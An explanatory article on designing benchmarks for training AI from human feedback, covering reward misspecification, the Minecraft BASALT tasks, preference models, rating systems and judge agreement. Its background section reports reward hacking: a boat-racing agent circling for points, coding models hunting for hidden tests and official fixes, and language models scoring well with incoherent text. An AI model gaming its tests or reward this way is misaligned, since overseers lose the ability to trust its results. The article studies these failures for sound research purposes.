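# Design of benchmarks for fine-tuning from human feedback: task length, feedback channels and evaluation reliability

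## Background: training and testing without a scoring rule

A benchmark for learning from human feedback is a standard test for methods that train an AI system on what people show, say or prefer. Researchers use these methods on tasks for which nobody can write down a correct scoring rule, such as summarising an article well or building a house that suits its neighbours. Without such a rule, the system needs something else to learn from, and the people running the test need another way to decide which system did best. Most designs rely on people for both, which is expensive, and two people may judge the same video differently.

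Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The scoring rule is a *reward function*, a program that scores the agent's behaviour automatically. The agent's only information about the task is the scores its actions receive, and it shifts towards the behaviour that earns the highest total.

The standard example of how this goes wrong is CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most players try to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced, and put the game into an internal benchmark. Its agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just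 after they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, yet it scored on average 20 percent more than human players, so the benchmark would have ranked it above them at racing. DeepMind (2020) explained the failure as a side effect of *reward shaping*, which means giving points along the way to make learning easier. The extra points changed which strategy was best.

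Much more capable systems still do this. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave current coding models hard software problems in an environment from which the answer could not leak. Nearly every model looked for it anyway, for instance by searching the project's history for the official fix or the file system for hidden tests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports exploit rates ranging from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

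### Rewards as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, traced the problem to treating the reward function as the definition of the task. A designer writes it with certain situations in mind. In their example she expects her robot to meet grass and dirt, so she rewards it for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. She leaves out lava because the training world has none. In a world with lava, the robot drives straight through. The proposed remedy is for the robot to treat the written reward as an observation about the true one, with a probability attached:

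P(written reward | true reward, training world) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the average true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training world, and β represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. If the training world has no lava, V is the same whether the true reward punishes lava or ignores it. The robot therefore cannot tell from the written reward which of the two is the true reward, so a cautious robot should keep away from lava.

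Learning from human feedback rests on the idea that if a written reward is only evidence, other evidence can supplement or replace it. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal*, the document behind the BASALT contests for agents in the video game Minecraft, use "feedback" for any information about what the designer intends, such as a demonstration or a choice between two attempts. For CoastRunners, OpenAI suggested that an agent imitating human players would have raced to the finish, since nearly all players try to, and that a very small amount of human evaluation might have stopped the circling.

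Human feedback can mislead as well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) points out that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would prefer from a machine. An agent that learns from people's verdicts may also learn to exploit their mistakes. In many methods, the agent learns from the scores of a *reward model*, which is trained on human feedback to predict how people would score behaviour. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes language models that reach high predicted scores with incoherent text, a failure similar to the one in CoastRunners.

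Ordinary reinforcement-learning benchmarks are poor places to test such methods. Researchers usually hide the game's score during training and check it afterwards, but the game's design may still reveal the goal. Shah and colleagues note in the proposal that in many Atari games an agent that does the wrong thing gets stuck or dies, so agents driven purely by curiosity tend to score well without any reward. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, a learner whose reward was the same at every step reached about a third of expert performance, because survival correlates with the score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had guarded against this problem by removing the rule that ended an attempt when a robot fell over. The proposal instead used an open world in which players pursue many different goals, so that survival is only weakly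 related to success at the goal the designer has in mind.

### Pre-training and fine-tuning

Many of the models that people now train on feedback have already been through *pre-training*, in which a model learns general abilities from a large body of data. The pre-training objective has little to do with the model's eventual use; a language model, for example, learns to predict the next word. *Fine-tuning* is further training that directs those abilities towards a particular task. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes how the second BASALT competition adopted this pattern in 2022, when participants could start from a model that already knew how to walk around and explore Minecraft. A pre-trained agent's failure is better evidence that it did not learn the task, since an agent starting from nothing may fail because it cannot climb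 a hill. However, a high score may come more from the starting model than from the feedback method, unless every method compared starts from the same model.

### A waterfall in Minecraft

In one BASALT task, the agent must build a beautiful waterfall and take a scenic picture of it. The agent starts in the mountains with two buckets of water. Minecraft has no camera, so the organisers treat another action as taking the picture. In some descriptions of the task this action is throwing a snowball, and in others it is ending the attempt.

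Part of this is easy to program, since pouring out a bucket is a definite event in the game and a few lines of code could award a point for it. However, an agent trained on that point might well empty the bucket at its feet, face a rock wall and stop. The designer could also require a minimum height, a distance and a camera angle, but each requirement is a guess about what people find scenic, and an agent can meet them all and still produce an ugly picture.

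The 2022 contest produced an example of this gap. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), which released the contest's recordings and verdicts, reproduces the form people used to compare two agents. They recorded whether each player created a waterfall and, separately, who chose the better location and who took the better picture. The winning team's agent made waterfalls about as often as human players but did poorly on location and picture, so a program that only counted waterfalls would have missed most of the difference.

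Training on demonstrations of the same task fails in another way. The organisers of the first contest supplied an agent trained by *behavioural cloning*, which copies the actions in human demonstrations. The agent learned to walk up to waterfalls but typically did not make any. In the proposal, Shah and colleagues suggest this is probably because most of the demonstrators' actions are walking and only a tiny fraction are pouring water.

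### Annotators and judges

People have two roles in this process. An *annotator* gives feedback that trains the agent, for example by building a waterfall for it to imitate or by choosing the better of two attempts by a half-trained agent. A *judge* watches finished agents and gives verdicts that determine their scores. In 2022 the organisers retrained the finalists' agents with at most ten hours of feedback from hired contractors. Judges recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, compared the submitted agents. The first contest had the same ten-hour limit (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*).

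If an annotator misunderstands the task, the agent learns the wrong thing, but a judge can notice this. A judge's own misunderstanding directly distorts the score. If annotators and judges share a bias, such as a preference for very tall cliffs, an agent that has learned it will score higher than it should. The 2021 proposal accepts this for a contest, on the grounds that participants should aim for whatever the judges will reward. That argument is weaker for a benchmark whose scores people later cite as evidence that a method learns what people want.

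Datasets, benchmarks and competitions settle different amounts of all this in advance. A dataset fixes the recordings. BEDD contains 13,928 videos of people doing the four BASALT tasks and 3,049 comparisons by judges, and anyone may train anything on them. A benchmark also fixes the tasks and the method of scoring. The BASALT benchmark has these rules:

- The agent sees only the image on the screen.
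- Nobody modifies the game environment.
- Any simplification of the controls applies to every method under comparison.
- Agents face the same listed *seeds*, the numbers that fix the generated world, and a rating system called TrueSkill turns the comparisons into scores.
- Human judges give the final verdicts.

A competition adds a deadline, a shared pool of judges and resource limits to the benchmark. In 2022, the limits were four days of retraining on specified hardware, ten hours of feedback, and 30 megabytes of participants' own data and models. The benchmark itself has no limit on feedback, so two teams can report comparable scores after using very different amounts of annotators' time.

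### What an hour of human time buys

The designer of such a test must choose how long the tasks last, which *feedback channels* (demonstrations, comparisons, written comments and so on) a method may use, and how to make the judging reliable. All of these draw on the same supply of human hours.

Christiano and colleagues showed annotators clips of one to two seconds. Each answer took three to five seconds on average, or 720 to 1,200 answers an hour. Compared with earlier research that asked about whole attempts, the short clips yielded about a hundred times as many answers for less than ten times the human time. Beyond a certain minimum, the time needed to judge a clip grew roughly in proportion to its length. The system learned more from a longer clip than from a short one, but less per frame.

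A short clip is enough to judge a backflip, but in the waterfall task the quality of the picture depends on what the agent built a minute earlier. BASALT judges therefore watched whole attempts. *BEDD* (Milani et al.) reports that they needed an average of 296 seconds per comparison for the waterfall and 375 for building a village house, or about 12 and 9.6 comparisons an hour respectively.

Judging the house task took only about a quarter longer than judging the waterfall task, even though human players took more than four times as long to complete it (391 seconds on average, compared with 84). One likely reason is that judges also had to fill in a page of questions and write a justification, whatever the length of the video. Individual times varied enormously, so the averages are rough. If judges watched all of an attempt lasting several hours, the viewing would take much longer than the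 written work.

Richer feedback channels also take more time or skill to use. A written comment takes longer to give than a choice between two videos, though it can explain that the waterfall is fine but the camera points at a tree. Demonstrations need someone who can do the task, whereas Christiano and colleagues wanted behaviour that people can recognise but not necessarily perform. The simplest way to deal with disagreement among judges is to collect more verdicts, as planned in the 2021 proposal. With a fixed number of hours, lengthening the task or the questionnaire leaves fewer verdicts with which to average out the disagreement.

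### Reliability, validity and reproducibility

*Reliability* is how far repeated judgements of the same behaviour agree. *SPHERE* (2025), a checklist for evaluating human-AI systems, distinguishes stability over time from consistency between versions of an evaluation, and also recommends measuring agreement between raters. *Validity* is how far a score measures what it is meant to measure. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), random error reduces reliability by scattering repeated results, while systematic error reduces validity by shifting them all in the same direction.

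The program that counts buckets of water is reliable because it returns the same answer every time. But it lacks what *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) calls content validity, meaning that an evaluation covers the full scope of its subject and not only a part that is easy to measure. Human judges can look at the right thing and still disagree about it. Adding judges helps with the disagreement but doesn't correct a bias they all share. If every judge favors the sunnier video even when the other is better, they will agree on the wrong winner, however many there are.

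An evaluation is *reproducible* if repeating it, perhaps with new judges, gives similar results. The 2021 proposal distinguishes this from *replicability*, which requires a rerun to give exactly the same scores. BASALT could not meet this stricter requirement, because the organisers can show the same videos again but cannot make different people give identical verdicts.

Other authors use these words differently, and some swap their meanings. *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (2018) traces the confusion through several fields, and *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (Belz, Shimorina and colleagues, 2021) notes that the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body in computing, swapped its own two definitions. Exact repetition is also rare in practice. Belz and colleagues collected 513 scores from attempts to rerun language-processing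 systems under the original conditions, and only 77 (15%) matched the original exactly. About a quarter of the differences were larger than 5%.

The looser standard requires deciding how similar the results must be. Belz and colleagues describe four teams that repeated the same study of an essay-grading system and found similarly large deviations from the published scores. Only one of the four concluded that the reproduction had failed.

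## The mathematics of human judgements: as training signal, as score and as agreement

The same model of how people choose describes both annotators' feedback and judges' verdicts, and predicts how often two judges should agree. *Inverse Reward Design* used a special case, in which a designer picks a written reward with probability proportional to exp(β × V).

### Feedback as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, even if the person never thinks of it as one. Better options are more likely:

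P(option) = exp(β × R(option)) / sum of exp(β × R) over all the options

R is the total reward of an attempt, and β represents how reliably the person picks the better options. Suppose someone could make one of three attempts at the waterfall task: a waterfall with a good picture (R = 2), a waterfall with the camera facing a rock (R = 1), or no waterfall at all (R = 0). With β = 1, the values of exp(βR) are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the probabilities of the three attempts are 67%, 24% and 9%. With β = 3, the best attempt has a probability of 95%. With β = 0, all three are equally likely.

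Jeon and colleagues justify the formula with Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. They assume that a person's choices fall short of the best option by some average amount, and otherwise assume as little as possible. The formula follows from these assumptions, and a larger shortfall gives a smaller β.

Some feedback, such as a push or a press of the off switch, is not itself an attempt and has no reward of its own. The formalism therefore matches each option to the behaviour it stands for. To move from one kind of feedback to another, one changes the options and this matching:

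| Feedback | Options | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two attempts shown | The attempt itself |
| Demonstration | Every attempt the person could have made | The attempt itself |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given a robot arm | The arm's original path, bent smoothly through the new point |
| Stopping the agent | Switch it off, or do nothing | The path so far followed by standing still, or the path the agent was going to take |

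For example, if an agent is about to walk off a cliff, doing nothing might be worth −5 and stopping it might be worth 0. With β = 1, a person would press the switch 99% of the time. The agent can use this probability to infer that its plan was bad if the person presses the switch, and probably acceptable if they don't.

A written instruction can also be treated as a choice among the instructions a person could have given. "Do not go into the water" is consistent with standing still, but a person who wanted the agent to stand still would have said so. An agent that considers these alternatives will not read the instruction as a request to stand still. Jeon and colleagues also cite evidence that people praise or punish an agent relative to what they expected of it, so they treat punishment as a choice of the expected behaviour over the actual one. If expectations rise as the agent improves,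 the same attempt may earn praise early in training and punishment later.

The options are given to the learner in a comparison, but it has to assume them in a demonstration. If the waterfall task allowed a hundred slightly different versions of the mediocre attempt, the chance of the best attempt would fall from 67% to under 3%, with β and the rewards unchanged. A learner that assumed the wrong options would therefore misestimate how much a good demonstration reveals.

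To learn from a choice, the agent multiplies the probability it gave each possible reward function by the chance of that choice if that function were the true one, then rescales the results to sum to one. If the errors in different pieces of feedback are independent, the agent can combine demonstrations, comparisons and corrections in the same way, with a separate β for each type.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, used this formalism to compare feedback channels. With five pieces of feedback of each type in a small grid world, demonstrations ruled out the most reward functions, because each one implies that the path shown is at least as good as every alternative from the same start. With unlimited feedback, comparisons ruled out the most, because they can rank any two attempts, including two bad ones, whereas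 a perfect demonstrator never shows which of two failures is worse. A stop signal gives information only about the attempt it interrupts. The proofs assume that the teacher makes no mistakes and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They also measure feedback in pieces rather than minutes of human time, so they do not establish which channel is best for a benchmark with a fixed number of hours.

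### What noisy rationality leaves out

The formula assumes *noisy rationality*, meaning that people tend towards the better option and their mistakes are random. With any positive β, the better of two videos has more than a 50% chance of being chosen. Real biases can break this rule. Suppose a cloudy video is better than a sunny one by 0.5, but sunshine adds 1 to how good a video looks. With β = 1, judges will pick the sunny video 62% of the time. No positive β can explain a majority for the worse video, so the learner will score the sunny one higher, and more answers will only strengthen this error.

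Short-sightedness is another systematic error. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that when a simulated person considered only near-term rewards, a learner that assumed noisy rationality inferred the reward very badly. Knowing the type of error often improved the inference considerably, even when the learner assumed the wrong size for it. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) tested the simpler remedy of keeping the formula and estimating β from the data. This helped but could not always account for biased behaviour.

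Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, instead gave each answer its own β. A language model estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a known bias, such as anchoring on a first impression, and then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k sets how sharply it falls. Suspicious answers therefore count for little. A reasonable answer to a misleading question keeps its full weight, because the estimate concerns the answer and not the question. The method depends on the language model recognising the bias, and a preference for sunny videos may not be on its list.

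*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) replaces noisy rationality with a model that allows a person to be consistently wrong and that adapts to that person over a short episode. The paper points out that if a model cannot explain what people do when the reward is known, nobody can use it to infer the right reward from their behaviour. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) gives a more optimistic result. It proves that, under mild assumptions about how people behave, the error in the learned reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. This fits with the bad results for short-sighted people, since noisy rationality models them poorly.

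The formula may also use the wrong quantity, since it usually scores a clip by adding up its rewards. An agent that spends a clip walking towards a good cliff earns no more than one that stands still, so the formula predicts that people will split evenly between the two, although most would choose the walker. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites a 2022 study in which *regret* predicted people's choices better than summed reward did. Regret is how far behaviour falls short of the best available, so it accounts for where the agent is at the end of the clip.

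### The Bradley–Terry formula

With only two attempts to choose from, the general formula becomes

P(A chosen over B) = exp(β × R(A)) / (exp(β × R(A)) + exp(β × R(B)))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(β × R(A)) gives

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (R(A) − R(B))))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. With β = 1 and a reward difference of 1, it gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The curve is S-shaped, steep where the attempts are about equally good and nearly flat where one is much better.

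Researchers train a reward model by adjusting its scores to make the observed choices as likely as possible. Each choice adds a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and training reduces the total penalty. If the model gives A a 73% chance, the penalty is 0.31 when the annotator picks A and 1.31 when she picks B. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes this as a form of logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes.

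The formula doesn't cover draws. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, counts a draw as half a win for each side when training on comparisons. Rankings of more than two attempts are easier to include. The person is assumed to pick the best attempt, then the best of those left, and so on, with the general formula giving the probabilities for each choice. OpenAI split rankings into pairs to train InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that fitting the ranking as a whole uses the data more efficiently than splitting it into pairs.

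### What comparisons cannot reveal

Adding 10 to the reward of every attempt changes neither the differences between rewards nor the predicted choices. As Liu and colleagues note, a learner can therefore recover only differences in reward from comparisons. Zhu and colleagues require the reward's parameters to sum to zero, which picks one of the equivalent versions. Even then, comparisons can show that one waterfall's reward is 1 point higher than another's, but not whether either waterfall is any good.

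A constant added to every *step* has a larger effect on longer attempts. An extra 0.01 per step adds 144 points over 14,400 steps but only 72 over 7,200. Comparisons can therefore reveal such a bonus between attempts of different lengths, but not between clips of equal length.

Doubling all rewards and halving β also leaves every prediction unchanged. A learner therefore cannot distinguish a careful annotator with mild preferences from a careless one with strong preferences unless β is known from another source.

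Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what a learner cannot determine about the reward even with unlimited human comparisons. If people compare clips of any length and their errors follow the formula exactly with a known β, the learner can recover the reward of every step that is possible in the environment. If people compare only whole attempts, the learner cannot tell when the reward arrived. For example, an attempt gets the same total whether it receives five points when the water is poured or five points at the end for having poured it. The best behaviour in that environment is also the same in both cases, so the ambiguity often does no harm.

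Judges who never erred would reveal only which of two attempts is better, because they would pick the better one every time, whether it was better by a little or a lot. With noisy judges, the split also indicates the size of the difference, so 55 to 45 suggests a small difference and 95 to 5 a large one. This works only if the noise has the assumed form. For example, a judge whose attention lapses on one video in ten would make a large difference look small.

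The strength of preference matters when outcomes depend on luck. In an example from Yu, one action always earns 0. Another earns 1 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, for an average of −1.1. The second action wins 90% of the comparisons, so a learner that only counts wins will choose it.

More answers from the same world also may not help. Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback from one world can leave the reward ambiguous when a second world allows differences between attempts that never occur in the first. The robot that never saw lava in training is a simple case. Skalse and colleagues show that a reward that fits unlimited demonstrations in one world can be arbitrarily wrong in another if the same action has different consequences there. Both results are reasons to collect feedback on many seeds that differ in ways that matter for the task.

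### Why length matters

Minecraft runs at 20 steps a second, so a twelve-minute attempt has 14,400 steps. A judge who compares two such attempts watches 28,800 steps of behaviour, but her choice of the better one provides at most 1 bit of information because there are only two possible answers. If she may also declare a draw, the maximum is the base-2 logarithm of 3, or about 1.6 bits.

The learner usually gets much less than the maximum information from a verdict, because the judge is noisy. Suppose two attempts are known to differ by 1 point, but either is equally likely to be the better one. With β = 1, one verdict raises the probability that the preferred attempt is better from 50% to 73%, a gain of 0.16 bits. A second independent verdict for the same attempt would raise it to 88%, and a third to 95%.

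The annotators who judged short clips for Christiano and colleagues could supply at most 720 to 1,200 bits an hour. The judges of BASALT's village-house task could supply at most about 15 bits an hour through their overall verdicts. The other questions on the form add some information. Milani and colleagues collected 27,905 answers in all, about nine per pair of videos, but the answers overlap, since a judge who prefers one house overall is likely to prefer its style as well.

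A verdict on a whole attempt also does not show which steps were good, which researchers call the *credit assignment* problem. Suppose the losing agent built the better waterfall but photographed a tree. The verdict shows only that this attempt had the lower total, which could be due to the pouring, the picture or the walk up the mountain. To separate their effects, the learner needs other pairs in which an agent pours well and photographs badly, or the reverse.

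Enough comparisons can solve the problem in principle. If the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, Zhu and colleagues show that the error in the weights shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), where n is the number of comparisons, so quadrupling the comparisons roughly halves the error. This holds for comparisons of whole attempts as well as single answers. However, the features usually come from a pre-trained model, which can have thousands of them. Liu and colleagues give 4,096 for LLaMA 7B, a fairly small language model. The guarantee is weak until n is much larger than d, and BEDD has only 3,049 comparisons across all four tasks. A learner may do better than the guarantee if only a few of the features matter.

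Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, studied length directly, using a thumbs up or down in place of a comparison. They divide an attempt of H steps into m equal segments, and the person rates each one. The probability of a thumbs up follows the same S-shaped curve, applied to the segment's total reward. They measured how much reward the learner loses while learning, compared with acting optimally from the start. The upper limit they proved for this loss contains the factor

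exp(H × r / (2m))

where r is the largest possible reward for a step. They also proved that no method can avoid an exponential factor of almost this size in the worst case. For an attempt of 100 steps with r = 0.1, the factor is 148 if the person rates the whole attempt and 1.6 if she rates ten segments.

The reason is that the curve flattens at high scores. An attempt worth 10 points gets a thumbs up 99.995% of the time and one worth 11 gets it 99.998% of the time, so their ratings almost never differ. Segments worth about 1 point each lie on the steep part of the curve, where a better action noticeably changes the ratings. Du and colleagues found that dividing the attempt more finely helps little if the person instead reports each segment's total as a number.

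These results do not directly apply to comparisons, because two long attempts can have similar totals, and the difference between them then falls on the steep part of the curve. The results also assume that people respond to the sum of the rewards. A person who responds to the average quality of a video would not reach the flat part of the curve just because the video is long, but one good action among 14,400 would barely affect her answer.

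Splitting attempts into clips also has a drawback. As in the waterfall task, a clip can leave out what makes an action good. A score for the whole attempt avoids this problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues, 2025) recommends a score with several levels at the end of each attempt, which is more informative than a yes or no. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* also used whole attempts to bring its simulated preferences closer to those of real people, even though this made credit assignment harder.

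Feedback tied to a moment is a compromise between clips and whole attempts. In Yu's method, several attempts start from the same situation, and the judge says which did better from a given moment on. The agent then credits the action at that moment according to how its continuation compared with the others. The judge still sees the consequences, but her answer no longer depends on what happened before that moment. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) lets the learner choose where to divide an attempt and into how many parts. A person can also choose the moment, and Jeon and colleagues suggest asking which stretch of a video was best. With 100 stretches to choose from, an answer could carry up to 6.6 bits, though finding the best stretch would take longer than naming a winner.

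The harm done by judges' errors also depends on which comparisons they affect. Yu shows that if a judge reverses 25% of her verdicts at random, the average training signal halves. Errors confined to near-ties do little harm, because the attempts are almost equally good. A habit of favouring the video on the left adds noise but does not push the agent in a wrong direction, provided the order of the videos does not depend on what the agents did. Randomising which video appears on the left is therefore a simple precaution.

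### From verdicts to a ranking

The Bradley–Terry formula can rank finished agents if the *skill* of an agent replaces the reward of an attempt and β is set to 1. If agent A wins 73 of 100 comparisons with agent B, the most likely difference in skill is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. The 95% range for A's true winning rate runs from about 64% to 82%. Close rivals require many comparisons. Estimating a winning rate near 50% to within five percentage points takes about 385, or some 40 hours at the pace of the village-house judges.

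Fitting the skills of many agents together makes use of indirect evidence. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should usually beat C, even if no judge has compared the two directly. This relies on each agent's skill being a single number, so the formula cannot represent a cycle in which C usually beats A.

*Elo*, a rating system that Arpad Elo designed for chess, applies almost the same formula one game at a time. The expected score of A against B is

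E = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A 73% chance of winning corresponds to a gap of 174 points. After each game, A's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K scales the change. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. Suppose A has 1,600 points, B has 1,500 and K is 32. Then A's expected score E is 0.64, so A gains 11.5 points by winning, loses 4.5 by drawing and loses 20.5 by losing. A loss changes the ratings most because it is furthest from the expected score.

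Elo gives recent games more influence, which suits chess players because their strength changes over the years. This is a drawback in a benchmark, because finished agents do not change, yet the same verdicts in a different order give different ratings. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to all the verdicts at once avoids the problem.

Milani and colleagues chose *TrueSkill* for BASALT instead, mainly because Elo does not measure how uncertain a rating is. TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed for matching players in online games, describes each agent's skill by a Gaussian, or bell curve, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. A new agent usually starts at μ = 25 and σ = 8.33. In each comparison, an agent's performance varies randomly around its skill with a standard deviation of 4.17. The agent with the better performance wins, unless the two performances differ by less than a *draw margin*,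 in which case the result is a draw.

Suppose two new agents meet, with the draw margin set so that equally skilled agents draw 30% of the time. The margin is then 2.27. Before the verdict, the difference between their performances has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of

c = √(8.33² + 8.33² + 4.17² + 4.17²) = 13.18

Agent A wins, so its performance must have exceeded B's by more than 2.27, or 0.172 in units of c. The part of a standard bell curve above that point has a mean of 0.911. TrueSkill raises A's mean by σ² / c times this number, or 69.4 / 13.18 × 0.911 = 4.8, and lowers B's by the same amount. The means are now 29.8 and 20.2, and each agent's standard deviation falls from 8.33 to 7.12. A draw would have left both means at 25 but reduced the standard deviations to about 6.5, because it would have shown that the two performances were close.

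Uncertainty also determines how far each rating moves. Suppose a new agent beats an established one with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of only 2. The new agent gains 6.3 points, while the established agent loses 0.4. In Elo, with a single K, the new agent would have gained as much as the established one lost. Unequal updates are useful when a researcher adds an agent to an existing leaderboard, since a few verdicts place it roughly while barely changing the other ratings.

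These scores are meaningful only within the group of agents compared. As with rewards, adding 100 to every agent's skill changes no prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary. If judges only compared humans with humans and programs with programs, their verdicts would not measure the gap between the two groups. BEDD's normalised TrueSkill scores, based on comparisons from all four tasks, are 0.73 for the winning program and 2.17 and 2.43 for the two human players. The program's 0.73 is relative to the other agents and is not the share of a task it completed. If the organisers had added another ten skilled humans, its normalised score would have dropped even though its videos were the same. For the same reason, scores from two years' contests are not comparable unless some agents took part in both.

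A high rank also means that an agent usually wins, but it may still do badly on average. Yu's example with the rare −20 applies here too. An agent that builds a slightly nicer house nine times in ten and burns down the village the tenth time would rank above one that always builds a plain house, because the ranking ignores how severe the damage is.

### Agreement between judges

The Bradley–Terry formula also predicts how often judges should agree. If each of two independent judges has a 73% chance of picking the better attempt, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

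0.73² + 0.27² ≈ 0.61

We should therefore expect fairly good judges to agree on only 61% of pairs when the attempts differ by 1 point. If their errors are independent, a majority of three such judges would be right 82% of the time, and a majority of five 88%.

Judges also agree by luck. If two people answer at random, half left and half right, they will agree on 50% of pairs. *Cohen's kappa* measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

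kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement the two judges would reach if each kept the same proportions of answers but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose both judges answer left for 35% of pairs, right for 35% and draw for 30%, and agree on 60% of pairs. The chance agreement is 0.35² + 0.35² + 0.30² = 0.335, so

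kappa = (0.60 − 0.335) / (1 − 0.335) = 0.40

Now suppose both call 80% of pairs draws, divide the rest equally between left and right, and agree on 80% of pairs. The chance agreement is 0.80² + 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.66, so

kappa = (0.80 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66) = 0.41

Kappa is almost the same here for 80% agreement as for 60%, because two judges who often answer "draw" will agree most of the time whatever they watch. In 100 pairs, the figures for 80% agreement could come from 70 that both judges call draws, 10 in which they name the same winner, and 20 in which only one of them names a winner. When one judge names a winner, the other then agrees only half the time. In the extreme case, if one judge answers "draw" to everything without watching and the other calls 80% of pairs draws, they still agree on 80%, but kappa is exactly 0.

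Kappa can be low even when the judges are careful. If most of the agents are equally good, "draw" is usually the right answer, and the few remaining pairs give the judges little opportunity to show that they agree. It is therefore best to publish the proportion of each answer alongside kappa.

Cohen's kappa applies to two judges who have both seen the same pairs. In a large evaluation, dozens of people may each judge a different selection. *Krippendorff's alpha* handles any number of judges and missing answers:

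alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

It also allows some disagreements to count more than others, whereas the basic kappa treats "left" against "draw" the same as "left" against "right". For example, if left is −1, draw is 0 and right is 1, and each disagreement counts as the square of the distance between the two answers, then "left" against "right" counts 4 and "left" against "draw" counts 1.

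This can change the result substantially. The judges in the earlier example agree on 60% of pairs and have a kappa of 0.40. On this scale, their expected disagreement is 1.40. If one of them says "draw" whenever they differ, the observed disagreement is 0.40 and alpha is 0.71. If they name opposite winners whenever they differ, the observed disagreement is 1.60 and alpha is −0.14, which is worse than chance.

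## Experiments with simulated feedback

Many tests of methods for learning from human feedback replace the human annotator with a program that has access to the right answers. Christiano and colleagues made this design standard in 2017. They took robot simulations and Atari games that already had a reward function and hid it from the agent, which received only comparisons between pairs of clips of its own behaviour. For each pair, the program chose the clip with the higher total hidden reward. The researchers then scored the agent on the hidden reward and compared it with an agent trained directly on that reward.

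Simulated answers arrive immediately, and rerunning the same program gives the same answers to the same questions. The final score also requires no human judges. Simulation saves a modest amount of money on a single run. Christiano and colleagues put the computing for one Atari game at about $25, and the five hours of labour for 5,000 human answers at about $36 at the US minimum wage. The saving grows when researchers repeat each run several times and remove parts of the method one by one to see what each contributes.

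In one of these ablations, the reward model learned only from clips collected at the start of training, and it captured only part of the true reward. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it played the same rally over and over. Methods may therefore need to request new comparisons as the agent's behaviour changes, which a benchmark with a fixed set of comparisons does not allow.

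### Simulated and human answers side by side

Christiano and colleagues also ran the same tasks with human annotators, mostly hired contractors. On eight simulated robot tasks, the agent performed almost as well with 700 simulated answers as one trained on the real reward, and slightly better than that with 1,400. They suggest that the learned reward gives credit to any behaviour that usually leads to reward, so the agent gets useful hints earlier. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. On most of the seven Atari games, 5,500 human answers worked about as well as the same number of simulated ones or slightly worse, and often matched 40% fewer simulated ones.

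These ratios are rough. Each human result comes from a single run, whereas the simulated results are averages of three or five. On two of the robot tasks, the annotator was one of the researchers.

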